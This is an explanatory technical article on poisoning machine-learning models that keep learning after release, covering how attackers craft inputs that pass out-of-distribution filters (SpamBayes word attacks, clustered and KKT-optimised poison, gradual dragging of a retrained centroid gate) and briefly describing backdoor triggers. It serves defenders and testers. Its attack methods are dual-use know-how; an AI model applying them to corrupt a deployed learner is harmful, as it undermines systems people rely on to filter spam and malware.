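# Poisoned inputs that pass an out-of-distribution gate and steer what a model learns

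## The gate, the learner and the attacker

Most machine-learning models stop learning after release, but spam filters, malware classifiers and network intrusion detectors often keep training on the inputs they receive. Mail, software and traffic change, and a model that stops learning becomes less accurate. Anyone who can send such a system an input can therefore try to influence what it learns. *Poisoning* means supplying training inputs chosen to change what a model learns. One common protection is a *gate*, a rule that scores each incoming input and lets the learner train only on those that look familiar enough.

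Attackers have tried to poison real systems that update themselves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists three cases. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned in real time from Twitter users in 2016, and the company withdrew it within 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter so that later malicious mail would get through. Someone also fed VirusTotal, a threat-intelligence service, many near-copies of one family of ransomware so that it would misclassify that family. In each case the attackers made their inputs after the system's release and relied on it to keep updating.

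### The loop

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, write the gated loop down in a bare form. Examples arrive one at a time, each an input $x_t$ with a label $y_t$. The learner holds parameters $\theta_t$, the numbers that fix its behaviour. If the example lies in the *acceptance region* $\mathcal{F}$, the set of all inputs that the gate lets through, the learner takes a small step that makes it fit this example better:

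$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta_t, x_t, y_t)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, which measures how badly the current model fits the example, and $\eta$ sets the step size. If the example lies outside $\mathcal{F}$, the learner discards it and leaves the parameters unchanged.

The gate usually defines the acceptance region by computing an *out-of-distribution (OOD) score* $s(x)$, which measures how unlike the reference data the input is, and accepting the input if $s(x)$ falls below a threshold $\tau$. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes the same arrangement for a learner that trains on one large batch. The defender fits the scoring rule to the collected data, discards the points above the threshold and trains the model on the rest. The collected data already contain the poison, so the attacker also influences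 the scoring rule. A deployed system has the same problem if its owner periodically refits the gate on the inputs it has accepted, because an accepted input can then change both $\theta$ and $\mathcal{F}$.

### How a gate scores an input

The simplest score is a distance. The gate stores the average of each class in the training data, its centroid, and measures how far the new input lies from it. A variant that Koh and colleagues call the slab defence counts only distance along the line joining two class centroids, on the theory that the other directions matter little to the classification. With neural networks the usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, compute on the network's internal features, typically the values in its last layer but one. With $e(x)$ for the features of $x$,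 $\mu_c$ for the mean features of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ for their covariance, the distance is

$$\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

so a displacement counts for less in directions where honest data vary a lot. A nearest-neighbour score does without centroids and takes the distance to the $k$-th closest stored example. Koh and colleagues set $k$ to 5. The acceptance region can then follow data of almost any shape.

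Other scores use a model of the data. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines the density score as $-\log p(x)$, where $p$ is an estimate of how common inputs like $x$ are among the reference data. A reconstruction score needs a second model $r$, trained to rebuild honest inputs so that $r(x) \approx x$. The score is the reconstruction error, which tends to be larger for inputs that break the learned pattern.

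The remaining scores come from the classifier's output. A loss score measures how badly a trained model fits an example, and computing it requires the label as well as the input. Prediction entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ over the class probabilities $p_k$, can be computed without the label. It is high when the model spreads probability over several classes and near zero when it puts nearly all of it on one.

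Whatever the score, the usual way to set the threshold $\tau$ is to score some honest validation inputs and choose $\tau$ based on their scores, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) does. An owner who chooses $\tau$ so that 95% of those inputs pass accepts a *false positive rate* of 5%, the share of honest inputs that the gate wrongly rejects.

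Detection papers use that term in two ways. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses it as above, for honest inputs that the detector flags. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) uses it for foreign inputs that the detector accepts when 95% of honest data pass. A reported "FPR95" of 20% therefore means under the first convention that the gate rejects a fifth of honest inputs while catching 95% of foreign ones, and under the second that it accepts a fifth of foreign inputs while passing 95% of honest ones. Neither figure measures how well the gate stops an attacker, because both come from a fixed collection of foreign inputs and an attacker picks inputs after studying the gate.

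Tightening the threshold narrows the range of poisoned inputs that can pass, but Wang and colleagues point out that a very small acceptance region also rejects clean examples and slows learning. It rejects unfamiliar clean examples first, and these are often the reason for learning after deployment.

### Familiarity and harm

A gate can miss foreign inputs even when no attacker is present. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a random foreign input scores as stranger than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifier had not learned features that distinguish cats from dogs because it had never needed them. Li and colleagues argue more broadly that feature scores measure whether the model's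 internal representation of an input is unusual, while uncertainty scores measure whether the model is unsure which known label to give. Neither detects whether the input comes from outside the training distribution.

For a gated learner there is a further problem, which would remain with a perfect detector. Damage comes from the step an input causes, and the score does not measure the step. Logistic regression, the learner that Wang and colleagues analyse, shows this in one line. With labels $+1$ and $-1$, a single example changes the parameters by

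$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\eta\,y\,x}{1+\exp(y\,\theta\cdot x)}$$

Suppose $\theta = (2,0)$ and the gate accepts the input $x = (2,1)$, so that $\theta\cdot x = 4$. With the label $+1$, the learner moves by about $0.018\,\eta x$. With the label $-1$, it moves by about $0.98\,\eta x$ in the opposite direction, about 55 times as far. Any gate that scores only $x$ gives both cases the same score. A gate that also scored the label would probably catch this crude example, but it still wouldn't measure the step. Small steps also add up if the attacker can send many inputs.

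An out-of-distribution gate works well enough against junk that arrives by accident, but it is much weaker against an attacker who chooses the points together. Koh and colleagues make the reasonable argument that poison resembling clean data should not change the model much, so an attacker has to use points that look different, which the defender can discard. But they also found that carefully coordinated poisoned points can each look normal, and need not have high loss under the model they have corrupted.

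An attacker needs the gate to accept an input and the resulting update to move the learner somewhere useful to the attacker. Wang and colleagues worked out how these two conditions interact for logistic regression when the attacker wants the learner to end up at a particular target model. They first rewrite every example with label $-1$ as its mirror image with label $+1$, which leaves the updates unchanged. If the acceptance region then contains even a short line from the origin in the direction from the current model to the target, a simple attack can come within any distance $\epsilon$ of the target, and the number of inputs it needs grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$. If the region fits inside a convex set with no point in the direction from the starting model to the target, no number of inputs will produce the target. A narrow gate therefore only slows this attacker down if it includes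 the useful direction. Excluding that direction can stop the attack on that target even if the gate is wide, but a gate's false positive rate does not show whether it does so.

Meeting only the first condition is *evasion*, which means altering an input so that a fixed model or detector misjudges it, without affecting what the model learns. Evidence that a detector resists evasion therefore addresses only half of the attacker's task. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the difference with spam. An evader disguises an advertisement, perhaps by replacing common spam words with rarer synonyms, without changing the filter. A poisoner sends harmless mail built from the words of a planned advertisement, then waits for the filter to retrain before sending the advertisement itself. In the paper's example, the harmless message "Watch what you buy now!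 Do you really want it?" uses the same words as the advertisement "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", so a filter that registers only which words occur cannot distinguish them.

Backdoors and clean-label attacks are two forms of poisoning that come up often. A *backdoor* is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the first published version, from 2017, the attackers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a target class. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to that class. The attacker needs access to the training data to plant the trigger and to the finished model's inputs to use it. In a *clean-label attack*, every poisoned example carries its correct label. Vassilev and colleagues regard this as the realistic case when the attacker can't control the labelling, as when anyone can submit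 a file to a malware service but its label comes from antivirus signatures. They add that clean-label backdoors typically require more poisoned examples.

### What a tester has to fix first

A claim that a gated learner is safe means little until the tester has said what the attacker may do. A spam filter that retrains on its users' mail makes a good case to think with, since nearly every assumption has a plain meaning there. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter, in a setting where an organisation retrains it periodically, perhaps weekly, on everyone's incoming mail. SpamBayes gives each word $w$ a raw score between 0 (a sign of legitimate mail, or "ham") and 1 (a sign of spam):

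$$P_S(w) = \frac{a(w)}{a(w) + b(w)}$$

where $a(w)$ is the share of the training spam that contains the word and $b(w)$ is the share of the training ham that does. Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and the word "invoice" occurs in 10 of the spam and 100 of the ham. Its score is 0.09. Now an attacker sends 101 messages that contain the word, and the filter trains on them as spam. The score rises to 0.52, and "invoice" no longer counts in a message's favour.

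The kind of harm an attacker can do depends on who assigns the labels. Nelson and colleagues assumed that attack mail always enters training as spam, which is its correct label. Under that assumption, an attacker can make the filter block legitimate mail but has little means of getting spam through. If attack messages enter as ham (legitimate mail) instead, they lower the spam scores of the words they contain. For example, the score of a word present in 100 spam and 10 ham messages drops from 0.91 to 0.48 after 101 attack messages. Nelson and colleagues note that ham labels could allow stronger attacks that put spam in the inbox. A system that learns from unlabelled inputs has to generate its own labels or learn without them, and the tester needs to know which it does.

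Attackers also differ in what they know. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish *white-box* attackers, who know the training data, the architecture and the settings, from *black-box* attackers, who can do little more than send queries. *Gray-box* attackers fall in between. An attacker without full access can compute the attack on a *surrogate model*, a copy or imitation of the target, and hope it also works on the target. The SpamBayes attackers knew the learning rule but not the victim's mail. Their crudest attack put an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words into each message. A list of 90,000 words common in Usenet discussions did considerably more damage because it was closer to how people write. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, recommend assuming a well-informed attacker. They cite the cryptographic rule that security must not depend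 on keeping the mechanism secret, and note that anyone who can listen to the same network traffic can learn roughly the same model.

The attacker's share of the training data depends on the unit used to measure it. Nelson and colleagues report that attack mail making up 1% of the training messages was enough to render SpamBayes unusable. They also acknowledge that the attack messages were extremely long. At 2% of messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. A limit on words per sender would have restricted the attack far sooner than a limit on messages. For a learner that updates after every example, the attacker's control over timing matters too. Wang and colleagues distinguish an attacker who knows the whole stream in advance and may insert inputs anywhere from one who knows only the past and has fixed slots to fill. They consider the second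 more realistic.

Real inputs also limit what an attacker can alter. The SpamBayes attackers could write any message body but could not freely choose the headers. Word counts must be whole numbers. Kloft and Laskov describe the typical outsider as having "append" but not "write" permission, meaning the attacker can add data but cannot change existing data.

Refitting the gate can greatly change which poisoned inputs pass. With a fixed nearest-neighbour gate, a poisoned input has to lie close to honest data. If the gate adds new inputs to its reference set, a tight cluster of poisoned inputs can pass in an otherwise empty region, because they are each other's neighbours. A centroid gate that keeps recomputing its centre has a related weakness, because inputs accepted at the edge pull the centre towards them.

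Finally, the attacker's aim may be general damage, one chosen error or a backdoor. General damage lowers average accuracy, but the other two can leave it almost unchanged, so a tester who checks only average accuracy will miss them.

The SpamBayes experiments show how much this one assumption can matter. Besides attacking the filter, Nelson and colleagues built a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. This gate is unusual because it is designed to measure harm directly. It trains a small filter with and without each new message, and rejects the message if including it leads to clearly more mistakes on a sample of 50 known emails. In a small experiment that Nelson and colleagues call preliminary, it caught every message from the dictionary attacks and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

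They then changed the attacker's aim from blocking mail in general to blocking one particular future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sent spam containing words likely to appear in that message. The learner, the labelling rule and the gate stayed the same, but this time the gate failed to separate the attack messages from ordinary spam, because it measured errors only on mail already received and the harm would fall on an email that had not yet arrived.

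## Finding the most harmful inputs that a fixed filter accepts

The SpamBayes attackers guessed which words would do the most damage. In 2018, Koh and colleagues instead used calculation to search for the inputs that a known filter would accept and that would cause a known learner to make the most errors after training. They studied only linear classifiers, which are far simpler than current AI systems. That simplicity lets standard mathematics solve much of the attacker's problem and makes it easy to trace why each filter fails.

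### The attacker's problem

The learner starts with a set of clean examples $D_c$. The attacker adds poisoned examples $D_p$, whose number is a fraction $\epsilon$ of the clean ones. The attacker knows the clean data, the training procedure and even the test set $D_{\text{test}}$ on which the defender will count errors. In simplified form, the problem is

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(\hat\theta; D_{\text{test}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad |D_p| = \epsilon\,|D_c|, \quad D_p \subseteq \mathcal{F}$$

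$$\text{where}\quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta\; L(\theta;\, D_c \cup D_p)$$

Here $L$ is a model's average loss on a set of examples. In the first line, the attacker chooses the points that do the most harm while all staying inside the acceptance region $\mathcal{F}$. In the second line, the learner responds by fitting its parameters to everything it has received.

To judge a candidate set of poison, the attacker has to work out which model the learner would train on it, which is itself an optimisation problem. This makes the attacker's task a two-level, or bilevel, problem. It usually has many local peaks, so a search that keeps moving uphill can stop at a mediocre attack, and no practical method guarantees finding the best one. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same bilevel form for attacks on neural networks. If the attacker wants one chosen error instead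 of general damage, only the outer goal, which scores the poison, changes.

Koh and colleagues made three simplifications to reach this form. They replaced the count of test errors with a smooth loss, because a count has no useful gradient for a search to follow. They also assumed that the filter discards no clean examples, which favours the defender because it rules out attacks that make the filter discard valuable clean data. Finally, they computed the acceptance region from the clean data alone and held it fixed while they optimised the poison. In the tests, the defender fitted the filter to the clean and poisoned data together, so the attack had to work despite using a slightly wrong acceptance region.

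### Clustering the poison

The tests used five filters, one at a time. Four use familiar scores: distance from the class centroid (the L2 filter), the slab variant of that distance, loss under a model trained on all the data, and distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour (the k-NN filter). The fifth, the SVD filter, uses singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data, and rejects points with a large component outside them.

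A handful of points can change what the k-NN, SVD and loss filters accept. A tight cluster passes the k-NN filter, and six copies of one point are enough. Tight clusters also pass any other nearest-neighbour gate that adds new inputs to its reference set. A cluster can pull one of the SVD filter's main directions towards itself, which shrinks the component that the filter measures. With the loss filter, training is more likely to fit a cluster than a lone point, because fitting one member fits them all, and points that the model fits well have low loss.

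Koh and colleagues proved that clustering the poisoned points does not weaken the attack against two common learners: logistic regression and the support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss $\max(0,\,1-y\,\theta\cdot x)$. If an attacker can produce some parameters $\hat\theta$ with any set of accepted points, the attacker can produce the same parameters with the same number of points or fewer, all placed at two locations, one per class.

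In an SVM, a poisoned point with positive hinge loss pulls the parameters in the direction $y\,x$. Ten such points from one class therefore exert exactly the same total pull as ten copies of their average. If the acceptance region for that class is *convex*, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, then the average of ten accepted points also lies inside it, so the filter accepts the copies.

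The theorem assumes two classes, a fixed acceptance region that is convex for each class, a learner that finds the exact minimum of its training loss, and an attacker who may use fractional copies of a point. Poisoning an SVM with $k$ classes can require $k(k-1)$ distinct locations, or 90 for the ten handwritten digits. In practice the region does not stay fixed, because moving the poison changes the fitted filter, but clustering the poison tends to change the region in the attacker's favour. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker could then add a little noise to each copy.

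### The room inside a distance filter

Clustering the poisoned points does not defeat the L2 and slab filters, because a small share of poison barely moves a class centroid as long as the filter rejects very distant points. The attacker instead has to search for the most harmful point within the permitted distance. When the data has many features, this search has a wide range of points to choose from.

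Suppose each honest input has 784 independent features, each with mean zero and variance one. The squared distance from the centre is a sum of 784 terms that average one each, so a typical honest point lies about $\sqrt{784} = 28$ units from the centre. An L2 filter has to accept points at that distance or it would reject about half of the honest data. Honest points are that far out because they are slightly off-centre in hundreds of directions at once, and they rarely lie more than three units out along any single axis.

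The attacker can therefore place every poisoned point 28 units out along one axis. If the poison amounts to 3% of the clean data, it shifts the mean along that axis by

$$\frac{0.03 \times 28}{1.03} \approx 0.82$$

standard deviations, although every poisoned point is at a perfectly ordinary distance from the centre. With four features instead of 784, the typical distance would be 2 and the shift only about 0.06.

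Checking each feature separately would catch this version, since a value of 28 stands out. The attacker can avoid that check by moving all 784 features by one unit each. No single feature is then more than one standard deviation from its average, but the point is still 28 units from the centre and the mean still shifts by 0.82, now along the diagonal. However, the variance along the diagonal rises from 1 to about 23, which covariance-based filters can detect.

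The harm from shifting the class means depends on how far apart the classes are. For example, a learner that assigns each input to the nearer class mean has an error of about 16% on clean data when the two means are two standard deviations apart. An attacker who pushes the means in opposite directions, each by 0.82 standard deviations at right angles to the line between them, tilts the boundary and raises the error to about 22%. If the means are eight standard deviations apart, the same shifts leave the error below 0.01%.

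### Three ways to compute the attack

Koh and colleagues built three attacks, each of which handles the two-level problem differently.

The *influence attack* works on the problem directly. It starts from some accepted poisoned points, calculates how a small movement of each would change the test loss, moves the points accordingly and then returns any that have left the acceptance region to the nearest accepted position. For a poisoned point $\tilde x$ the slope is, up to a constant factor,

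$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde x} = -\,g^{\top} H^{-1}\, \frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial\theta\,\partial\tilde x}$$

The rightmost factor measures how moving the point changes its training-loss gradient with respect to the parameters. The matrix $H$ is the curvature of the training loss, and its inverse converts that change in gradient into a change in the trained parameters. The vector $g$ is the gradient of the test loss and converts the parameter change into a change in test loss. The formula avoids retraining the model after every small movement of the point, but computing with $H$ is slow and the search can get stuck at a local maximum.

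The *KKT attack*, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum, splits the problem in two. The attacker first picks a bad model for the learner to end up with, which Koh and colleagues call the decoy parameters $\theta_{\text{decoy}}$. A decoy should make many test errors but fit the clean training data fairly well, because a small amount of poison cannot keep the learner at a model that fits the clean data badly. Koh and colleagues found candidates by training models on the clean data plus label-flipped copies of test examples.

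With the decoy fixed, the attacker no longer has to simulate training. The decoy is the learner's solution if all the pulls on the parameters cancel out there. For an SVM the attacker therefore looks for accepted points $x_+$ and $x_-$, one from each class, that minimise

$$\big\|\, g_c - \epsilon_+ x_+ + \epsilon_- x_- + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{decoy}} \,\big\|^2$$

where $g_c$ is the average slope of the loss on the clean data at the decoy, $\epsilon_+$ and $\epsilon_-$ are the amounts of poison in each class, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the learner's regularisation, a penalty on large parameters. For fixed amounts of poison this is a convex problem, which standard software solves quickly. The decoy also gives the attacker control over the loss filter. If the attack works, the trained model will resemble the decoy, so the attacker can require each poisoned point to have low loss under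 the decoy.

The *min-max attack* replaces the test loss in the attacker's goal with the loss on the combined training data, so the attacker tries to raise the same quantity that the learner tries to lower. If the loss is convex, the order of maximization and minimization can be swapped. The attack then repeatedly finds the accepted input that the current model fits worst, adds it to the poison and updates the model.

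An earlier version of the min-max attack often chose points that the final model still fitted badly. The loss filter caught many of them and held the error on the Enron spam dataset to 10%. Koh and colleagues fixed this by also requiring each point to have low loss under a decoy. The substitution is still an approximation and works only if the test data resemble the clean training data. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) instead maximises the clean training loss exactly, but for a learner without a filter.

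Text data was also difficult because word counts must be whole numbers, and all three attacks produce fractional ones. Koh and colleagues rounded each count up or down at random in a way that kept it the same on average. Rounding increases the length of the vector of counts. A message with a count of 0.1 for each of 5,116 words has length 7.2, but after random rounding about a tenth of the counts become 1 and the length grows to roughly 22.6, which may put the message outside the L2 filter. They therefore made the optimiser limit the expected squared distance after rounding instead of the distance before it.

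### What the attacks achieved

In the main tests, the attacker added poison equal to 3% of the clean data (about 124 messages for the Enron dataset), and each filter discarded the highest-scoring 5% of each class. Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately against the same poison and counted only the damage the attack did against the most effective filter.

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Features | Clean error | Error with 3% poison |
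|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Spam or legitimate email | 4,137 | 5,116 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB | Positive or negative film review | 25,000 | 89,527 | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish | Dog or fish in an image | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 | Handwritten 1 or 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | No appreciable change |
| MNIST | Ten handwritten digits | 60,000 | 784 | 7.5% | 14% |

The figure for the ten-digit task covers only the L2 and loss filters. On Enron, the three attacks reached similar error rates with very different running times. The KKT attack took 27 seconds to bring the error to 17%, whereas the influence attack took 286 minutes even with a graphics processor. The min-max attack needed 28 minutes to process its first decoy, which gave an error of 23%.

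The increase on Enron is about 21 percentage points, seven times the attacker's share of the data. It is this large partly because of the loss function. If a learner directly minimised its number of training mistakes, poisoning could raise its error rate on the clean training data by at most 3 percentage points. Beyond that, the original model would make fewer mistakes overall, even if it got every poisoned example wrong. Minimising mistakes directly is computationally hard, so learners use substitutes such as the hinge loss, which has no upper limit. A few points far on the wrong side of the boundary can therefore outweigh many clean points near it.

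A simple filter can be enough when conditions are favourable, as they are for MNIST-1-7. This dataset has 784 features, as in the example above, but they are not independent, and a linear model separates the two digits almost perfectly. Koh and colleagues suspect that high dimension and poor separation make a dataset easier to attack, though they leave the question open. The result also agrees with a certificate that Steinhardt and colleagues had already computed for the L2 and slab filters on this dataset.

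Of the five filters, the L2 filter was essential, because without it a single point can lie arbitrarily far away and change the model arbitrarily. Removing the slab filter let the influence attack reach 4% error on MNIST-1-7 with only 1% poison. The loss filter lowered the error on Enron by a few percentage points. The k-NN and SVD filters had almost no effect on the attacks.

The older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried did much worse. None got past the filters, because their designers had not taken filters into account. Even an older gradient method that Koh and colleagues modified to respect the L2 and slab limits raised the Enron error to only about 10%, and the loss and SVD filters removed its scattered points. A defender who tested only these attacks would have concluded that the SVD filter worked.

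### Mistaken assumptions and regularisation

These attackers knew almost everything, and their attacks did less damage when they couldn't see the test set. Koh and colleagues hid it and let the attacker optimise against the clean training data instead. The min-max attack still raised the Enron error to 19.0%, compared with 23.7% when the attacker knew the test set. Error under the KKT attack fell from 22.6% to 16.5%, and under the influence attack from 18.3% to 10.9%. The influence attack weakened most because it tunes its points to the particular test examples.

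They also tested a learner that makes a single pass over the data, which is closer to how a deployed system updates than exact minimisation is. The attacks remained effective against every filter except the loss filter, which greatly reduced the damage. The same happened when the learner used logistic loss and the attacker had planned for hinge loss. The loss filter depends on the trained model, so an attacker who mispredicts the model will also mispredict which inputs the filter accepts. An attacker could compensate by aiming for a lower loss than the filter requires, but this would weaken the attack somewhat.

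With the L2 filter, stronger regularisation generally increased the error that the poison caused, even though penalising large parameters limits how far any one example can move the model. A strongly regularised model has less freedom to fit the poison and the clean data together, so it compromises between them and its predictions on clean data get worse. When regularisation was a tenth of the strength that the attacker had planned for, the influence attack's error fell below 10%, but the min-max attack still produced 22% error. Stronger regularisation sometimes helped the loss filter, because the change in the model let the filter catch points that would otherwise have passed.

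The direction of this effect depends on the setting. Demontis and colleagues (2019) found that poisoning worked better against less regularised image classifiers, but they used no filter and had few training examples relative to the number of features. An owner therefore cannot rely on regularisation for protection without testing it on their own system.

### Attack strength and detectability

A filter that fails to stop an attack can still weaken it. In *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) measured this effect for LASSO, a form of linear regression that drops less useful features by setting their weights to zero. They started from an existing attack that moves a poisoned point to wherever it does the most damage. The point usually ends up at the edge of the range the attacker allows, and for features such as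 income or word counts, that range may have no natural limit.

They mixed two such points with 40 honest ones from each of three datasets, which covered spam, credit approval and votes in the US Congress. Three of the four outlier detectors that they tried gave the poisoned points the highest scores every time. They then subtracted a penalty from the attacker's objective:

$$W'(x) = W(x) - \phi\,\Lambda(x)$$

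where $W$ is the damage, $\Lambda$ measures how much the point looks like an outlier, and $\phi$ sets how much the attacker cares. In the version they tested, the penalty was infinite if the point lay further than a chosen distance from its nearest honest neighbour, and zero otherwise. The new points rarely received the highest scores, even from detectors that use quite different rules.

To measure how much a filter limits the damage, Frederickson and colleagues added one poisoned point to 50 honest points from an artificial two-class dataset and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. Without a filter, the poisoned point reduced accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. With a filter that rejected points more than 1, 3 or 5 units from their nearest neighbour, the best attack that still passed reduced accuracy to 94.1%, 94.2% and 93.9% respectively. The filter prevented about three quarters of the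 damage at all three thresholds. Like Wang and colleagues, they warn that a strict threshold also rejects honest data when the data drift.

Making a single point look less suspicious does reduce the harm it can do, but the relationship between suspicion and harm isn't fixed. An attacker can make up for weaker points by sending more of them, and placing them together can even make each one look less unusual, as it did with the k-NN filter. The size of the loss in this experiment also depends on the small artificial dataset. With only two features, an accepted point has much less room to vary than it would among thousands of word counts.

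More recent work finds that a filter can itself do harm. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, attacked models that predict a number, such as a house price or the interest rate on a loan. Their attacker weighs damage against detectability with a single setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha\,L(D_{\text{val}}, w^*) - (1-\alpha)\,R$$

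The first term is the trained model's error on validation data, and $R$ rises as poisoned points move beyond the ordinary scatter around the clean model's predictions. Both terms are rescaled so that neither dominates. The attacker knows the data and the model but not which defence the victim uses.

They tested three defences on four datasets. TRIM repeatedly refits the model to the points with the smallest errors, Huber regression reduces the weight of large errors, and SEVER removes points with an unusually large effect on the parameters. When the attacker put most weight on stealth ($\alpha = 0.1$), most of these defences left the model less accurate than no defence did. All three treat badly fitting points as suspect. If the poison fits about as well as clean data, TRIM can discard clean points while keeping the poison, which then makes up a larger share of the remaining data.

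Stealthy attacks also did less damage to the undefended model, so a defence that made things worse was not necessarily facing a severe attack. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also allow the attacker a larger share of the data than the 3% in the earlier tests. They argue that this is realistic for industrial sensors, because many devices share the same flaw and compromising another one takes little extra effort. The owner of a gated learner needs to test it with the gate off as well as on to tell whether the gate reduces the damage or adds to it.

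### Linear models and fixed filters

The mathematics that makes these attacks efficient mostly depends on linear models. With a convex training loss, any training procedure that runs to completion reaches the same minimum, so the attacker can predict the trained model. Training a neural network can produce many different models, and poison that works with one random starting point may fail with another. For neural networks, the two-point theorem and the exchange of steps in the min-max attack no longer apply, and the KKT condition no longer identifies which model the learner will reach. An attacker can still move points along an estimated slope, as the influence attack does, but without any guarantee about the result.

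This makes the attack harder to calculate, but neural networks are still vulnerable. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also attacked small neural networks that predict numbers, and most of the defences again fell short. On the loan data, the defences did worse than they had with linear regression. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* describes MetaPoison, a two-level attack designed to scale to deep networks.

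The Dogfish result is also limited because Koh and colleagues let the attacker set the 2,048 features, which come from a neural network, to any values. A real attacker would have to find an image that produces those values, and such an image may not exist. The Enron and IMDB attacks are more realistic because the poison consists of valid word counts, though the words don't have to form sentences that a human reader would accept.

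Treating the acceptance region as fixed weakens the attack slightly when the attacker controls 3% of the data. Recomputing the region as the attack progressed raised the Enron error by only a few percentage points, because so little poison hardly moves the class centroids. With poison equal to 30% of the clean data, the difference was much larger. On MNIST-1-7, the influence attack added 1.1 percentage points of error when it treated the filter as fixed, and 7.5 when it also exploited the poison's effect on the filter.

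## Calculating how far accepted inputs can drag a retrained gate

A gate that is repeatedly refit on the inputs it accepts gives an attacker more opportunities than a fixed filter does. Each accepted input shifts the gate slightly, so the attacker can next successfully send inputs that the gate would previously have rejected.

Analysis of this process began with an email virus detector. In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) recalls that he and his Berkeley colleagues designed the detector without considering that its training data might contain malicious examples. In 2006 he and Anthony Joseph worked out how much effort it takes to attack a simpler detector that never discards old training data. Kloft and Laskov extended the analysis to detectors that do discard old data and to attackers who control only part of the traffic.

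### A ball that follows its own data

The gate is a ball of radius $r$ around the mean $c$ of $n$ past inputs. It accepts a new input $x$ if $\|x-c\| \le r$, then updates the mean to include it. The radius stays fixed because attackers could also target an automatic rule for changing it. The ball is both the learned model of normal data and the rule that decides which inputs the model learns from. Attacks on a separate learner's parameters over time need a different analysis.

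The attacker wants the gate to accept one particular input $A$, such as a malicious web request, that now lies outside the ball. If $A$ is $D$ radii beyond the boundary, the centre has to move $D$ radii towards it. The best single step is to send an input at the point on the boundary that faces $A$:

$$x_i = c_i + r\,a$$

where $a$ is the direction from the original centre to $A$, as a vector of length one. The mean moves in proportion to $x-c$, and the gate limits the length of $x-c$ to $r$, so no other accepted input moves the centre further in that direction. The attacker then repeats the step on the new boundary. Kloft and Laskov call this attack greedy because it maximises the gain from each input separately.

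### If the gate remembers everything

Suppose the gate keeps all its data. The first poisoned input is one of $n+1$ points and moves the centre by $1/(n+1)$ of a radius, the second moves it by $1/(n+2)$, and so on. After $i$ poisoned inputs the displacement in radii is

$$D_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k} \;\le\; \ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

An attacker who needs a displacement of $D$ must therefore send at least $n(e^{D}-1)$ inputs. With $n = 1{,}000$, a displacement of one radius takes about 1,718 inputs, and five radii take about 147,400. Nelson and Joseph proved this exponential growth, and Kloft and Laskov later gave the shorter proof used here.

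These figures are for a gate that refits after every input. If the gate refits in batches, every point in a batch has to lie inside the old ball, so a single batch, however large, moves the centre by less than one radius. Moving the centre by one radius takes at least 3,000 poisoned inputs with two refits and about 1,870 with ten. Infrequent refitting limits how fast the attacker can move the centre, but with about ten refits or more it adds little to the number of poisoned inputs needed.

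Old data limits how far an attacker can move the mean, but it limits the effect of legitimate changes just as much. After a million inputs, the next thousand account for 0.1% of the weight in the mean, whether they come from an attacker or from customers whose habits have changed. Kloft and Laskov conclude that keeping all the data defeats the purpose of a detector that learns as it runs.

### If the gate forgets

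A gate can follow change by giving each new input the same weight, no matter how long it has been running:

$$c_{i+1} = c_i + \frac{1}{n}\,(x_i - c_i)$$

The influence of old data then fades at a constant rate. If honest traffic settles around a new centre and the gate accepts it, the gap closes by about 63% after $n$ inputs and by 99% after $5n$. The attacker benefits from the same constant weight. Every poisoned input on the boundary moves the centre by exactly $1/n$ of a radius, so

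$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}$$

With $n = 1{,}000$, an attacker needs 1,000 inputs to drag the gate one radius and 5,000 to drag it five. Doubling $n$ doubles the number of inputs the attacker needs, but it also makes the gate adapt half as fast to legitimate changes in the data.

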